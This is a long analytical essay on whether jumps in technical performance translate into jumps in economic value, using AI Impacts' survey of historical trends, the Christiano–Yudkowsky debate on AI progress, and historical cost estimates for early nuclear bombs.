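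Small gains in reliability can greatly increase the share of long jobs a machine finishes. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A machine that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish fewer than 1% of its jobs, but one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish 90%. If the machine starts with a 5% error rate and halves it every year, the share of jobs it finishes rises from under 1% to 8%, 28%, 53% and 73% over four years. Even so, users need not see a sudden gain. If human workers finish half of these jobs for the same money, the machine overtakes them in the third year by only three percentage points.

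Users also differ in what they need. Suppose a price falls by 10% a year. If the most that buyers will pay varies by no more than 10%, everyone may start buying in the same year. If it varies tenfold, the last buyer joins 22 years after the first. AI Impacts doubts that AI will suddenly become much more valuable when it overtakes humans, because people differ widely in skill and a machine's advantage over them varies from task to task. A threshold is more likely to matter if it is the same for everyone, like the width of an ocean or a legal safety standard.

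A related effect arises when a machine has to replace a person completely. A self-driving car must be adequate at every part of driving before anyone lets it on the road, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety could then jump once these cars are common. AI Impacts replies that new technology can usually help people before it replaces them, as navigation computers already help drivers. But it accepts that this doesn't work for every ability, because a human driver can't use a computer's fast reactions.

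If people can see a threshold coming, they can pay to cross it early, so crossing it may bring them little net gain at first. AI Impacts gives the example of a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful at 500 metres per second. If the cost of making such a gun then kept falling by 10% a year, it would take another 44 years before buyers got the full hundredfold advantage. This is the timing argument again, so it also fails when nobody foresees the threshold or when no amount of money could have reached it sooner. AI Impacts presents it as a theoretical argument and does not know how well the evidence supports it.

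### Christiano and Yudkowsky on smooth progress

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how often these exceptions occur. Christiano argues that before anyone can build an extremely useful technology, someone can usually build a slightly worse one that is nearly as useful. He applied this argument to AI and predicted that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten.

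In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, Christiano reduced the reasoning behind this forecast to two claims. The first is that when many people are making slow, steady progress on something, giant jumps are surprising and account for only a minority of the total progress. The second is that when something is worth a lot of money, many people will usually be working on it. Christiano meant both as descriptions of what typically happens, not as laws, but they still rule some things out in practice. Christiano would not be shocked if a hand-picked successful project produced ten times what its research had cost, but would find it crazy for a $1 billion project to start bringing in $100 billion a year.

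Yudkowsky accepts that every technology has precursors, but denies that a precursor with 95% of the ideas must have even 10% of the effect. For example, the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower than their successful one. Similarly, a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with most of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions.

Yudkowsky's clearest example is the nuclear reactor, which depends on the multiplication factor, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. At 0.999, one fission leads to about a thousand in total and the reaction dies out. At 1.001, only 0.2% higher, the reaction keeps growing and is more than twenty thousand times as strong after ten thousand generations. This shows that a smooth change in an input can produce a very abrupt change in the output, but not that economic value usually depends on technology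 in this way.

Yudkowsky also expects regulation to hide gradual progress. If the law keeps useful but imperfect products off the market, their improvement won't raise anyone's income, and the first economic effect may come from a system powerful enough to get around the law. Christiano answered that factories, solar panels, semiconductors and mining equipment could all improve a lot, and that the whole world is unlikely to block all of these improvements.

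A harder problem for Christiano is deciding what counts as a crowded field. Yudkowsky thinks major advances often come from a thinly funded part of a large field, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did in transport. The aeroplane looks like a big jump by a few people if the field is aeroplanes, but like part of steadier progress by many people if the field is transport. The wider definition is usually the right one for judging whether a jump carries over to value, because most travellers care about how quickly and cheaply they get somewhere, not which machine takes them.

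Yudkowsky also used an analogy to argue that general intelligence in machines might earn little until shortly before it becomes overwhelming. An investor in the distant past who wanted to own the fastest animals would have put money into cheetahs and perhaps copied falcons, but would have ignored humans, who were still not the fastest creatures a thousand years ago. Humans became the fastest only when they built cars, very late in their history. Christiano replied that the analogy leaves out the most important use of AI. Long before a general AI system makes the best robot, it could help engineers design robots, and that would already be valuable enough to attract huge investment.

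Readers of the exchange then raised the example of cars replacing horses. Breeders had improved horses for centuries, and an investor who extrapolated from their progress would have missed the car. Christiano replied that many bad cars came before the good ones, and that cars replaced horses slowly. A new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, improves faster and eventually overtakes it. The critics thought this made the problem worse, because people pay little attention to the new approach while it is still bad.

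Both sides are partly right, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose horses deliver 1% more transport per dollar each year, while cars start at a tenth of the horses' level and improve by 20% a year. Cars catch up after 13 years. From then on, the transport travellers can buy per dollar grows by 20% a year instead of 1%, but it doesn't jump at the crossing. The first full year afterwards brings as much progress as 18 years of horse breeding, so yearly data would show a discontinuity of 17 years. In monthly data, no single reading would jump ahead by as much as two years. An investor who watched only horses would be surprised, while one who tracked both would have had more than a decade of warning.

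It therefore matters where a new approach starts. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, which gives Yudkowsky's side, identifies the key disagreement as whether early human-level AI will improve mainly because existing systems move along their curves or because new systems appear on much steeper ones. In a reply included there, Grace is interested in whether one system does much better than the one before it. A steeper curve produces that kind of jump only if the new system is already well ahead when people first use it.

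Tests of their views have had mixed results. Yudkowsky at first thought that EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from very little practice, contradicted Christiano's view. He conceded the point after an outside estimate put the improvement at about fourfold, in line with earlier years. Yudkowsky also gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025, while Christiano settled on about 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. But game-playing and contest mathematics are measures of performance, so neither result is much evidence of whether economic value grows smoothly.

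### When a jump carries over

The mechanisms can act one after another. The hundredfold improvement in a step that makes up 95% of a product's cost is a technical jump of 233 years, but the jump in the product's cost is 142 years. If a single firm owns the process and sells in the market described above, its cost falls from 60 to 3.6 but its price falls only to 52, a jump of about seven years for buyers. A technical jump is most likely to reach users when all the conditions in the middle column hold at once.

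| Mechanism | A technical jump tends to carry over when | It tends to shrink or disappear when |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of investment | Discovery or permission comes long after the method would have paid, or no weak version is possible | People adopt the method as soon as it pays, or spend its advantage on getting it sooner |
| Search effort | Few people have worked on the valued metric, or the available improvements are large | Many people have worked on it and found many small improvements, so the jump is confined to a metric they neglected |
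| Cost share | The improved step makes up most of the cost, or the invention also removes other costs | Other steps make up most of the cost and stay as expensive as before |
| Pricing | Rivals copy the process quickly, or the inventor is also the user | One seller controls the process and the old producers' costs set the price |
| Thresholds | The jump takes many users past the same minimum, which they could not have paid to reach earlier | Performance is still below the minimum, or already well above what users need |

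## A survey of 38 technological trends

If most jumps in performance produce smaller jumps in value, jumps should be rarer in metrics of value than in metrics of performance. AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 trends using broadly similar methods, and a few of those trends measure value, so its survey is a natural place to test this prediction.

### Choosing the trends

The roughly ninety suggestions came from questions on Facebook and Quora, conversations, the bounties, and a search of Google Images for graphs with abrupt bends. For each suggestion it took up, AI Impacts looked for several metrics that the invention might have changed. If someone had reported that fishing hooks suddenly became much stronger, for example, it might have looked for data on the hooks' strength, their cost, and how many fish each could catch. Its choice of metrics depended heavily on what data it could find. About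 fifty suggestions remained unexamined or unfinished at the end of 2019. The completed work consists of 21 case studies covering 38 trends.

AI Impacts describes the collection as heavily skewed towards large discontinuities, and treats its totals as a loose upper bound for similar trends.

Twenty of the 38 trends, or 53%, had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more. There were 88 discontinuities in all, 39 of them large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14:

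- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the *Great Eastern*
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858
- its successor in 1866
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge in New York
- the atomic bomb
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- the superconductor of 1987

Large robust jumps made up 14% of the total progress in an average trend, and 38% in trends that had at least one. Christiano's claim that giant jumps account for only a minority of progress therefore holds even in this sample, which AI Impacts assembled by looking for giant jumps.

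### Which metrics jumped

AI Impacts sorted the trends into features, performance proxies and value proxies. It also separated *product* metrics, which describe things people use, such as ships and cotton gins, from *technical* metrics, which describe physical quantities, such as the energy of particles in an accelerator. A few trends describe a whole industry or society.

| Kind of metric | Trends | Trends with a discontinuity | Discontinuities | Large discontinuities |
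|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 13 | 73 | 32 |
| Technical features | 8 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Product performance proxies | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All others, including value proxies | 8 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 38 | 20 | 88 | 39 |

At first sight, this strongly supports Grace's conjecture that metrics improve more smoothly the closer they are to what people want. Product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while product performance proxies averaged 0.3. All 14 large robust discontinuities were in features. The five discontinuities in the bottom row are all in the number of books produced in Western Europe, and none counts as robust because the data are so coarse.

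The Paris Gun illustrates why a feature might jump so easily. It fired shells about 25 miles into the air, which put it 227 years ahead of the altitude trend, but altitude was only a by-product of range. The gun carried a small payload, wore out its barrels quickly and was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city, which was enough for its purpose of frightening Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. If so, the jump came more from one army's new interest in such a gun than from an advance in engineering.

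Progress can be discontinuous even in products that people use directly. Product trends had around four times as many discontinuities per trend as technical ones, although they were less than twice as likely to have any. People use bridges and tall buildings every day, but their sizes jumped repeatedly. Three measures of particle accelerator performance showed no discontinuity. Trends in the size of some object averaged more than five discontinuities each. Anyone with enough money can decide to build something unusually big, and size is seldom the purpose of building it. So the conjecture has to be about how close a metric is to the purpose of an activity, which is harder to judge than whether people use the product.

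The 73 discontinuities in product features are also much less independent than they look. They come from only five groups of trends:

| Group | Trends | Discontinuities |
|---|---|---|
| Heights of structures and buildings | 4 | 25 |
| Ship sizes | 4 | 21 |
| Speeds across the Atlantic | 3 | 16 |
| Altitude | 1 | 6 |
| Bridge spans | 1 | 5 |

The four height trends overlap heavily. They cover the tallest structures ever built, the tallest freestanding structures ever built, the tallest freestanding structures still standing at the time, and the tallest buildings. The Pyramid of Djoser therefore counts three times and the Empire State Building four times. Thirteen structures account for all 25 height discontinuities.

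This overlap weakens the evidence that product features jump more often than product performance proxies. Thirteen of the 16 features had a jump, compared with two of the six performance proxies. If chance decided which 15 of these 22 trends had jumps, two or fewer of the performance proxies would have one about 5% of the time. But if each group of overlapping features counts once, only five of eight features had a jump, and that probability rises to 30%, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

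The contrast between product features and performance proxies also depends on some debatable classifications. The two performance proxies with a jump are cotton cleaned per person per day and the airspeed record for aircraft. The three speeds across the Atlantic count as features, even though speed is arguably as close to the purpose of sending a message as to the purpose of flying. If those three trends counted as performance proxies instead, that category would have jumps in five of nine trends, with 18 discontinuities, eight of them large. Performance proxies would still look smoother than the remaining features, which would have jumps in ten of 13 trends, but the contrast would be much weaker.

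### Zero out of three

None of the survey's three value proxies had a discontinuity. AI Impacts names two of them, the real price of books and the cost-effectiveness of explosives. The third is presumably one of two other metrics in the case studies that take costs into account: the cost of cleaning a given value of cotton, in AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning*, or the full cost of treating syphilis, including time and side effects, in AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020).

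How surprising is zero out of three? If value metrics have jumps at a rate of p, and the three are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³. The survey's other categories provide some natural values for p:

| If value metrics jumped as often as | Share of trends with a jump | Chance of zero out of three |
|---|---|---|
| Product features | 81% | 0.7% |
| All 38 trends | 53% | 10% |
| Technical features | 50% | 12.5% |
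| Product performance proxies | 33% | 30% |

Finding no jumps in three value metrics would be unlikely if such metrics had jumps as often as product features do, but unremarkable if they had them as often as the survey's trends in general. The 95% upper bound on the true share of value metrics with a jump is about 63%, because at that rate three trends would all be smooth one time in twenty. Even the top row is less decisive than it appears, because counting each group of overlapping features once lowers the share of product features with a jump to 63% and raises the chance of zero out of three from 0.7% to 5%.

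If both candidates for third place belong in the count, the result is zero out of four. That would happen 5% of the time at the overall rate and 6% at the technical rate. This is somewhat stronger evidence for smoothness, but only if the four verdicts are reliable.

The cost findings aren't very reliable, as AI Impacts itself points out. It collected no data series for the cost of cleaning cotton. Based on output per worker, how quickly planters adopted the new gin, and the growth of the cotton harvest, it concluded that a large jump was doubtful but a moderate one possible. For syphilis, it compared the treatments qualitatively and tentatively guessed that penicillin did not bring a large jump in costs. Only books had a price series, for England, and Grace considered it too uncertain to support much of a conclusion. The cost estimates for explosives were very rough.

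Suppose, for illustration, that value metrics really did jump as often as product features, in 81% of trends, but poor records hid half of those jumps. Researchers would then find a jump in about 41% of value trends, and they would find none in a set of three trends 21% of the time. If the records showed every jump, that would happen less than 1% of the time.

The trends also cover different lengths of time. The height series begins around 10,000 BC, while the image-recognition series that AI Impacts used to assess AlexNet, an influential AI system, consists of three annual contests. A trend that spans thousands of years has more opportunities to jump than one that spans a few decades. Good price records rarely go back as far as monuments do, so value metrics would tend to show fewer jumps per trend even if they jumped equally often per century.

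Selection could work in the same direction. Grace notes that two kinds of trend might jump equally often, while people notice jumps in one more easily. A pyramid is visible from miles away and newspapers report record-breaking ships, but a sudden fall in the cost of an ordinary product might never have been suggested to AI Impacts.

A more basic problem is that the survey contains only one test of whether a large robust jump carried over, and the cost data for that test are poor. A test requires a value metric for an event that clearly caused a technical jump, and of the ten events behind the large robust discontinuities, only the atomic bomb has one. AI Impacts didn't examine how the telegraph cables changed the cost of a message, or how the George Washington Bridge changed the cost of crossing the Hudson. The other value metrics are for inventions with weaker technical jumps or none. The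 cotton gin's jump in output per worker was moderate and not robust, the jump in book production after the printing press was not robust either, and penicillin showed no clear jump in cure rates.

### Jumps and changes of rate

The survey's most suggestive pattern is that sharp changes in the rate of progress tend to coincide with discontinuities. In Grace's quick count, 15 trends had a sharp change of rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. At most six of the other 23 trends had any discontinuity. If the relationship is real, a jump is a reason to expect further fast progress rather than a return to the old pace.

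Part of the overlap may come from the method, which can record a lasting change of rate as two moderate jumps. The overlapping series also inflate the count. Grace did not measure the changes of rate carefully and recommended checking the relationship before relying on it.

Still, in some cases the change of rate clearly mattered much more than the jump. In 1943, the argon flash, a very bright light source, raised the record for light intensity about 45-fold, roughly a thousand years of progress at the previous rate of around half a percent a year. Over the next 65 years, mainly because of lasers, the record grew by an average of 90% a year, which compounds to a factor of about a billion billion. The 45-fold jump is negligible by comparison, and Grace did not consider it robust.

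The same pattern could bring large gains in value without a jump. Suppose a new method doubles performance but also costs twice as much, so users at first get no more for their money. If output per dollar then grows by 10% a year instead of the previous 2%, after a decade it will be 38 years ahead of the old trend. But each year would bring only about five years of progress at the old rate, so yearly data would contain no ten-year discontinuity. A technical jump may therefore be a useful sign that value is about to rise quickly, even when the jump itself doesn't carry over.

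### Other surveys

Nuño Sempere tried to get around the selection problem by starting from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been looking for jumps. Sempere considered 50 technologies, mostly by reading their Wikipedia entries, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the discontinuities, or 24% of the 50 technologies, seemed big. Sempere guessed that about a third of those twelve, or 8% of all the technologies, would pass AI Impacts' test for large robust discontinuities. In AI Impacts' own sample, 32% of trends had one.

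Sempere's list of technologies is fairer than AI Impacts', but the verdicts are more subjective. Of the eight technologies that appear in both surveys, Sempere marked seven as plausible big discontinuities, while AI Impacts found discontinuities in only three, all of them large and robust. Readers of encyclopaedia articles may see jumps that disappear once someone collects the data, or the data may be too poor to show jumps that really happened. Sempere leaned towards the second explanation, and objected in particular that AI Impacts had not counted the fall in book prices after the printing press as a discontinuity. If it is counted, AI Impacts' result for value proxies becomes one out of three, about the same rate as for product performance proxies.

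Sempere's notes also include a case where cost seems to have fallen very abruptly. An automatic bottle-blowing machine introduced in 1905 could make 17,280 bottles in 24 hours with two-man crews working 12-hour shifts, while a crew of six men and boys made 2,880 a day by hand. A gross (144 bottles) cost 10 to 12 cents by machine and $1.80 by hand, at least a fifteenfold difference. That is more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, unless bottles had already been getting cheaper by about a quarter every year. The example would be stronger if the notes gave the earlier price trend and made clear whether the figures include the cost of the machine. Even so, it is a reason not to conclude from three or four poorly documented trends that costs never jump.

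The management researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis found in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005) that technologies often stand still for long periods and then improve in abrupt steps. This is compatible with AI Impacts finding no discontinuity in nearly half of its trends, because many steps are too small to put a technology ten years ahead. For example, a metric that improves by 61% every fifth year, and not at all in between, has the same long-run growth as one that improves by 10% a year, so each step is worth only five years of progress.

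*Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* (Anderson and Tushman, 1990) comes closer to the question of value because it defines a discontinuity by price and performance together. By this definition, a machine that performs ten times as well at ten times the price is not a discontinuity. The atomic bomb may not qualify either, if performance means explosive energy. But a list of such discontinuities leaves out technical jumps that didn't improve cost-effectiveness, so we can't use it to estimate what fraction of technical jumps did. Park and Magee's statistical criticism also applies to this literature.

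## Nuclear weapons: energy per kilogram and energy per dollar

The survey's cost comparison for the atomic bomb covers only the explosive. Records from the 1940s and 1950s allow rough estimates of the cost of destroying a target, which is closer to what air forces were paying for.

### A gap in physics

Engineers compare explosives by *relative effectiveness*, the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of the explosive. Gunpowder scores about 0.5. Chemists raised the record to about 2 over roughly a thousand years. In 1945 Fat Man, the plutonium bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki, reached about 4,500. The figure of 7,000 years of progress for this jump is based on an exponential trend, but AI Impacts still gets more than 3,000 years with a straight line, or with an exponential that leaves out gunpowder. If anything, the comparison slightly understates the jump, because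 the bomb's mass includes its casing and the other figures are for bare explosive.

The cause is the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms, while nuclear weapons draw on the much stronger force inside the nucleus. In a table that Grace took from Wikipedia, TNT holds 4.6 megajoules per kilogram and hydrogen, the richest chemical fuel, holds 142. The next source up is the weakest nuclear one, at about 580,000, and uranium holds about 80 million. Fat Man delivered only about one four-thousandth of uranium's energy per kilogram, but that was still 2,000 times as much as the best chemical explosive.

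No cruder design could have filled the gap between conventional explosives and the first nuclear weapons, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. Grace concludes that even centuries of low-budget research would have produced no nuclear weapons until powerful ones suddenly appeared.

The 7,000 years therefore mostly reflect the size of the gap and how slowly chemical explosives had improved, not 7,000 years' worth of research by the Manhattan Project. In the introduction to *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie et al., 1946), the political scientist Frederick Dunn guessed that the project had compressed perhaps several decades of work on atomic energy into a few years.

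### The price of the explosive

AI Impacts estimated what each explosive cost per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate | $5,600 | $1.18 a pound, with 42% of TNT's energy |
| TNT | $10,500 | About $5.20 a pound |
| Early atomic bombs, marginal cost | $16,800 | $335 million for 20 kilotons |
| Early atomic bombs, average cost | $111,000 | $20 billion for nine bombs of 20 kilotons |
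| US plan reported in 2013 | $400 | $60 billion for 3,000 weapons of 50 kilotons |

The marginal cost is the cost of one more bomb once the factories exist. The average cost is the total cost of the Manhattan Project divided by the nine bombs the United States had built by the end of its 1946 tests in the Pacific.

Almost every number here is unreliable. The $335 million is $25 million in 1945 dollars, adjusted for inflation, and it comes from an anecdote. Before the flight to Nagasaki, an admiral asked the pilot, Charles Sweeney, whether he knew what the bomb cost, and Sweeney said about $25 million.

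Other people involved in the project gave figures that imply both higher and lower costs. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, estimated that continuing to make bombs would cost $500 million a year, according to Time's *The Atomic Age Sanctity Security*. At $25 million each, that would pay for twenty bombs a year, far more than the country was then making, so each bomb may have cost more. But J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, expected the unit cost to fall to about $1 million even with the existing factories. At that price, a ton of TNT equivalent would cost about $670 in 2014 dollars, a sixteenth of the price of TNT. So the finding that the bomb brought no improvement in energy per dollar depends heavily on what Sweeney told the admiral.

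This estimate of the average cost is probably too low. AI Impacts treats the $20 billion as 2014 dollars, but Schwartz's *The Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons* gives a similar total of $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. The average rises to about $144,000 per ton with the other estimate AI Impacts quotes, $26 billion in 2014 dollars.

AI Impacts dates its prices for conventional explosives to 1920, but they come from a congressional hearing on a 1918 spending bill. US consumer prices rose by about a third between those years, so correcting the date would raise the inflation-adjusted price of TNT to nearly $14,000 a ton. The conventional prices are also for raw explosive, whereas the atomic figure is for a complete weapon.

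Grace's 2015 post introduces another error by comparing a 200-kiloton bomb costing $25 million with $21 million of TNT. These figures only make sense for 20 kilotons. The TNT would cost about 50 cents a pound at 20 kilotons, close to the 44 cents given at the hearing, but only 5 cents a pound at 200 kilotons.

Without an earlier price trend, even perfect figures for 1945 would not give the change in years.

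### Area instead of energy

Armies don't buy energy for its own sake, and a very large explosion wastes most of it on the centre of the target. A blast spreads through a volume, so the distance at which it can still knock down a building grows only as the cube root of the yield. The area destroyed grows as the square of that distance:

area destroyed ∝ yield^(2/3).

For 20,000 tons this gives about 740, so one 20-kiloton bomb flattens about as much ground as 740 separate one-ton charges. The TNT for those charges would cost less than $8 million in 2014 dollars, compared with $335 million for the bomb. By this measure the atomic bomb was about 43 times more expensive than TNT.

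In 1964 the staff of Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, made a similar adjustment. They measured the arsenal in "equivalent megatons", which account for how blast effects vary with yield.

But someone has to carry 740 one-ton charges to the target and space them out evenly while people on the ground shoot back.

### One bomber instead of a fleet

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the official study of what bombing had achieved in the war, estimated that doing the same damage to Hiroshima with ordinary bombs would have taken 220 B-29 bombers carrying 2,100 tons, more than half of it incendiaries. Nagasaki would have taken 125 bombers carrying 1,200 tons. The Survey assumed similar conditions over the target and the average accuracy of the last three months of the war.

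These tonnages are much closer to what the area rule predicts than to the energy released. Hiroshima's bomb yielded about 15,000 tons, which the rule equates to about 600 one-ton charges. The Survey's figure is three and a half times that, which is plausible since some real bombs miss or land on ground already destroyed.

Oppenheimer testified to the Senate in December 1945 that he had seen an estimate of $10 a pound for delivering explosive to the enemy, which he called "surely not a crazy one" (reprinted in Ptak, 2019). That is $20,000 a ton, or about $190,000 for each B-29 in the Survey's hypothetical raids. The explosive cost roughly 40 to 50 cents a pound in 1945 money, or 4% to 5% of the cost of delivering it. Energy per dollar of explosive therefore leaves out nearly all of what an air force spent.

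Combining these figures gives a different result for each metric. The table uses 1945 dollars and a price of $25 million for the atomic bomb. It leaves out the cost of the few aircraft needed to deliver the bomb, which would add little.

| What the buyer gets | Cost by conventional means | Atomic bomb at $25 million |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kilotons of energy, explosive only | $16 million | 1.6 times as expensive |
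| The blast area of 20 kilotons, explosive only | $0.6 million | 43 times as expensive |
| 20 kilotons of energy, delivered | $400 million | 16 times cheaper |
| The damage at Nagasaki | $24 million | About the same |
| The damage at Hiroshima | $42 million | 1.7 times cheaper |

The last two rows come closest to measuring what the buyer wanted, and they show little or no improvement. The fire raids of March 1945 give a rough check. In ten days, B-29s dropped 9,373 tons of bombs on four Japanese cities and destroyed 31 square miles. At $20,000 a ton, that is about $6 million per square mile. The Hiroshima bomb, at $25 million, destroyed a little over four square miles, which is also about $6 million per square mile. The first raid, on Tokyo, burned 15 square miles with 1,667 tons, at little more than $2 million per square mile.

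Oppenheimer, by contrast, told the senators that atomic bombs were 10 to 100 times cheaper for the same area destroyed and more than 100 times cheaper for the same tonnage. The disagreement comes almost entirely from the assumed price of a bomb. His tonnage figure implies that a 20-kiloton bomb costs less than $4 million to make and deliver. At the $1 million per bomb he expected, the Nagasaki bombing would have been 24 times cheaper than conventional raids, and the Hiroshima bombing 42 times cheaper.

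Oppenheimer was describing a future policy, though, and the first bombs were expensive. Sweeney's figure may be especially misleading for Hiroshima, because that bomb used enriched uranium instead of plutonium. Schwartz reports that uranium enrichment took 63% of the Manhattan Project's budget and plutonium production 21%. Dividing the project's whole cost, about $2 billion at the time, among the nine bombs gives over $200 million per bomb, five to nine times the cost of the raids it replaced.

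### Prices in the 1950s

Bombs soon became much cheaper. In June 1958 the US Atomic Energy Commission announced Plowshare, a programme to find industrial uses for nuclear explosions (Nevada National Security Site, 2023). The reasoning, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program*, was that nuclear explosions offered relatively inexpensive energy. *Industrial Development* gives the rough prices that the commission released so that companies could work out the economics. Making and firing a fission device of a few tens of kilotons would cost about $750,000, and a device of up to five megatons, with 95% of its energy from fusion, about $1 million.

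A dollar in the late 1950s was worth about eight 2014 dollars. Taking "a few tens" as 30 kilotons, the prices compare as follows:

| Explosive | 2014 dollars per ton of TNT equivalent | 2014 dollars per blast area of a one-ton charge |
|---|---|---|
| TNT | 10,500 | 10,500 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | 16,800 | 455,000 |
| Fission device, late 1950s | 205 | 6,400 |
| Five-megaton device, late 1950s | 1.60 | 280 |
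| US plan reported in 2013 | 400 | 14,700 |

If the $25 million figure is right, the real price of a fission bomb fell about 55-fold in about thirteen years. Fusion bombs then provided more than 150 times the yield for a third more money. The largest American test, in 1954, was a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to Naval Gazing's *Nuclear Weapon Destructiveness*.

So energy per dollar did jump, but more than a decade after energy per kilogram. If, for illustration, conventional explosives had been getting 2% cheaper each year, the five-megaton device would have been about 400 years ahead of the trend. Even at 10% a year, it would have been about 50 years ahead. AI Impacts saw no jump because it looked only at the war and the years just after it.

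The commission was the only seller, so it could have subsidized its prices. Schwartz's totals suggest any subsidy was modest. The United States spent $409 billion in 1996 dollars developing, testing and building about 70,000 warheads, or roughly $9 million each in 2014 dollars. The commission's two prices come to about $6 million and $8 million.

Nuclear forces were expensive even though warheads were cheap, because warheads made up only 7% of the cost of the whole nuclear programme. The aircraft, missiles, submarines and other systems for delivering them cost $3.2 trillion.

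Supporters of the nuclear build-up in the 1950s promised "a bigger bang for a buck" and expected nuclear weapons to replace conventional forces. Schwartz finds that the United States instead built up enormous nuclear and conventional arsenals, which wiped out any savings. By the late 1950s the military had also found that early nuclear weapons needed so much technical support and security that they cost much more to deploy than expected. The armed services had little reason to economise on warheads, because the Atomic Energy Commission paid for them out of a separate budget.

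The 2013 plan is more expensive per ton than either device from the 1950s, but its designers were not trying to maximise yield. One of the planned bombs, with a yield of up to 50 kilotons, was to replace a bomb of up to 360 kilotons. Energy per dollar no longer measures progress once the customer stops wanting bigger explosions.

### Why the first bombs were not a bargain

The idea that people take up a technology when it becomes just worth the money does not explain the bomb, though Grace notes that it seems to at first, because the bomb was both a sudden advance and extremely expensive. The explanation requires investors who considered the project earlier and decided to wait, and there were none. Physicists mostly began to think a bomb was plausible only from about 1939. A July 1941 report by the MAUD Committee, a group of British scientists, was a turning point for American work, according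 to OSTI, the US government's office for scientific and technical information. Once governments took the idea seriously, they paid for it almost immediately.

If nuclear weapons were discovered late, the first ones should have been cheap for their explosive energy, unless the United States paid extra to build them quickly. Grace supports this explanation by noting that enriching uranium by several methods in parallel made up about half the project's cost, and that other countries' later bomb projects were much cheaper. Prices fell steeply after the war, as expected if haste had inflated them, but ordinary learning and mass production would also have lowered them. American output rose from a handful of bombs in 1945 to 644 a year around the time Dwight Eisenhower became president, and to more than 7,000 in 1960.

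The price also mattered less to the U.S. government than to most buyers. Time's *Atomic Age Tomorrow* put the $2 billion at roughly two weeks of American war spending. The government had little reason to ask whether TNT was cheaper by the ton when that sum could buy a chance of ending the war.

Grace also took the fact that energy per dollar stayed level as some support for the idea that metrics people care about improve in many small steps. The prices of the 1950s weaken that support. People already cared about the cost of explosives before 1945, and however long they searched, they would not have found a chemical that delivered the energy of a ton of TNT for $1.60.

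### How abrupt was it?

Christiano's *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* makes a similar estimate, using cost per death. It puts traditional firebombing at about £5,000 per death, tentatively converted to $10,000, and assumes about 100,000 deaths per atomic bomb. On those figures, the atomic bombs dropped in the war were competitive with firebombing even including the full cost of the Manhattan Project. By 1950, when the stockpile had passed 100 weapons, atomic bombs were about ten times cheaper than firebombing.

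Two of the inputs need correcting, but the corrections roughly cancel. The Survey put the dead at about 100,000 for both cities together, which halves the deaths per bomb, and £5,000 was worth about $20,000 at the wartime exchange rate. The Survey's totals for Japan also give a similar cost for conventional bombing. Conventional raids dropped about 160,000 tons of bombs on the home islands and killed about 230,000 people, which comes to about $14,000 per death at Oppenheimer's cost of delivery.

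According to Christiano, nuclear weapons took about four years to make and another four to substantially overtake conventional explosives, at a time when the world economy doubled about every 20 years. A tenfold gain over five years is very fast, but it is closer to a change in the rate of progress than to a one-day jump in August 1945.

Christiano doesn't count the bomb as support for the smooth view. He considers the case for a discontinuity much stronger here than for any other technology, because of the gap in energy densities and because costing more is almost the only way a nuclear weapon could be worse. He therefore thinks the smooth view implies no strong prediction about the bomb. He sees no major discontinuity in nuclear power, although it draws on the same dense energy. Energy density matters less for a power station, which can have its coal delivered by train, than for a bomber,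 which has to carry its explosive to the target.

Christiano also guessed that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons, but not a two-year lead, would give a country a decisive military advantage. Several readers disagreed. The United States had a monopoly for just over four years, from July 1945 to August 1949, and did not use it to dominate the Soviet Union. One reader noted that the United States had fewer than 100 bombs even in 1948, and that slow B-29s would have had to carry them past jet fighters. Another replied that these limits were partly a choice, since a country that intended to use its monopoly would have kept up wartime production.

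### Choosing the metric afterwards

Whether the bomb looks like a jump depends on the metric, and critics of this kind of analysis object that one can always find some metric on which an invention looks smooth. If the claim that progress is smooth in *something* would fit any history, it is useless for prediction. On this view, a forecaster in the 1930s would have learned more from nuclear physics than from any trend line for explosives.

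A related complaint is that energy per dollar doesn't measure what made the bomb important. One reader of Grace's post argued that $25 million worth of TNT can't replace a government's ability to destroy a city at the press of a button, because the conventional equivalent takes far more logistical effort and political will. A reader of Christiano's post proposed measuring the time needed to destroy each target instead. Conventional bombing could do as much damage as an atomic bomb, but it took a whole campaign rather than a single mission.

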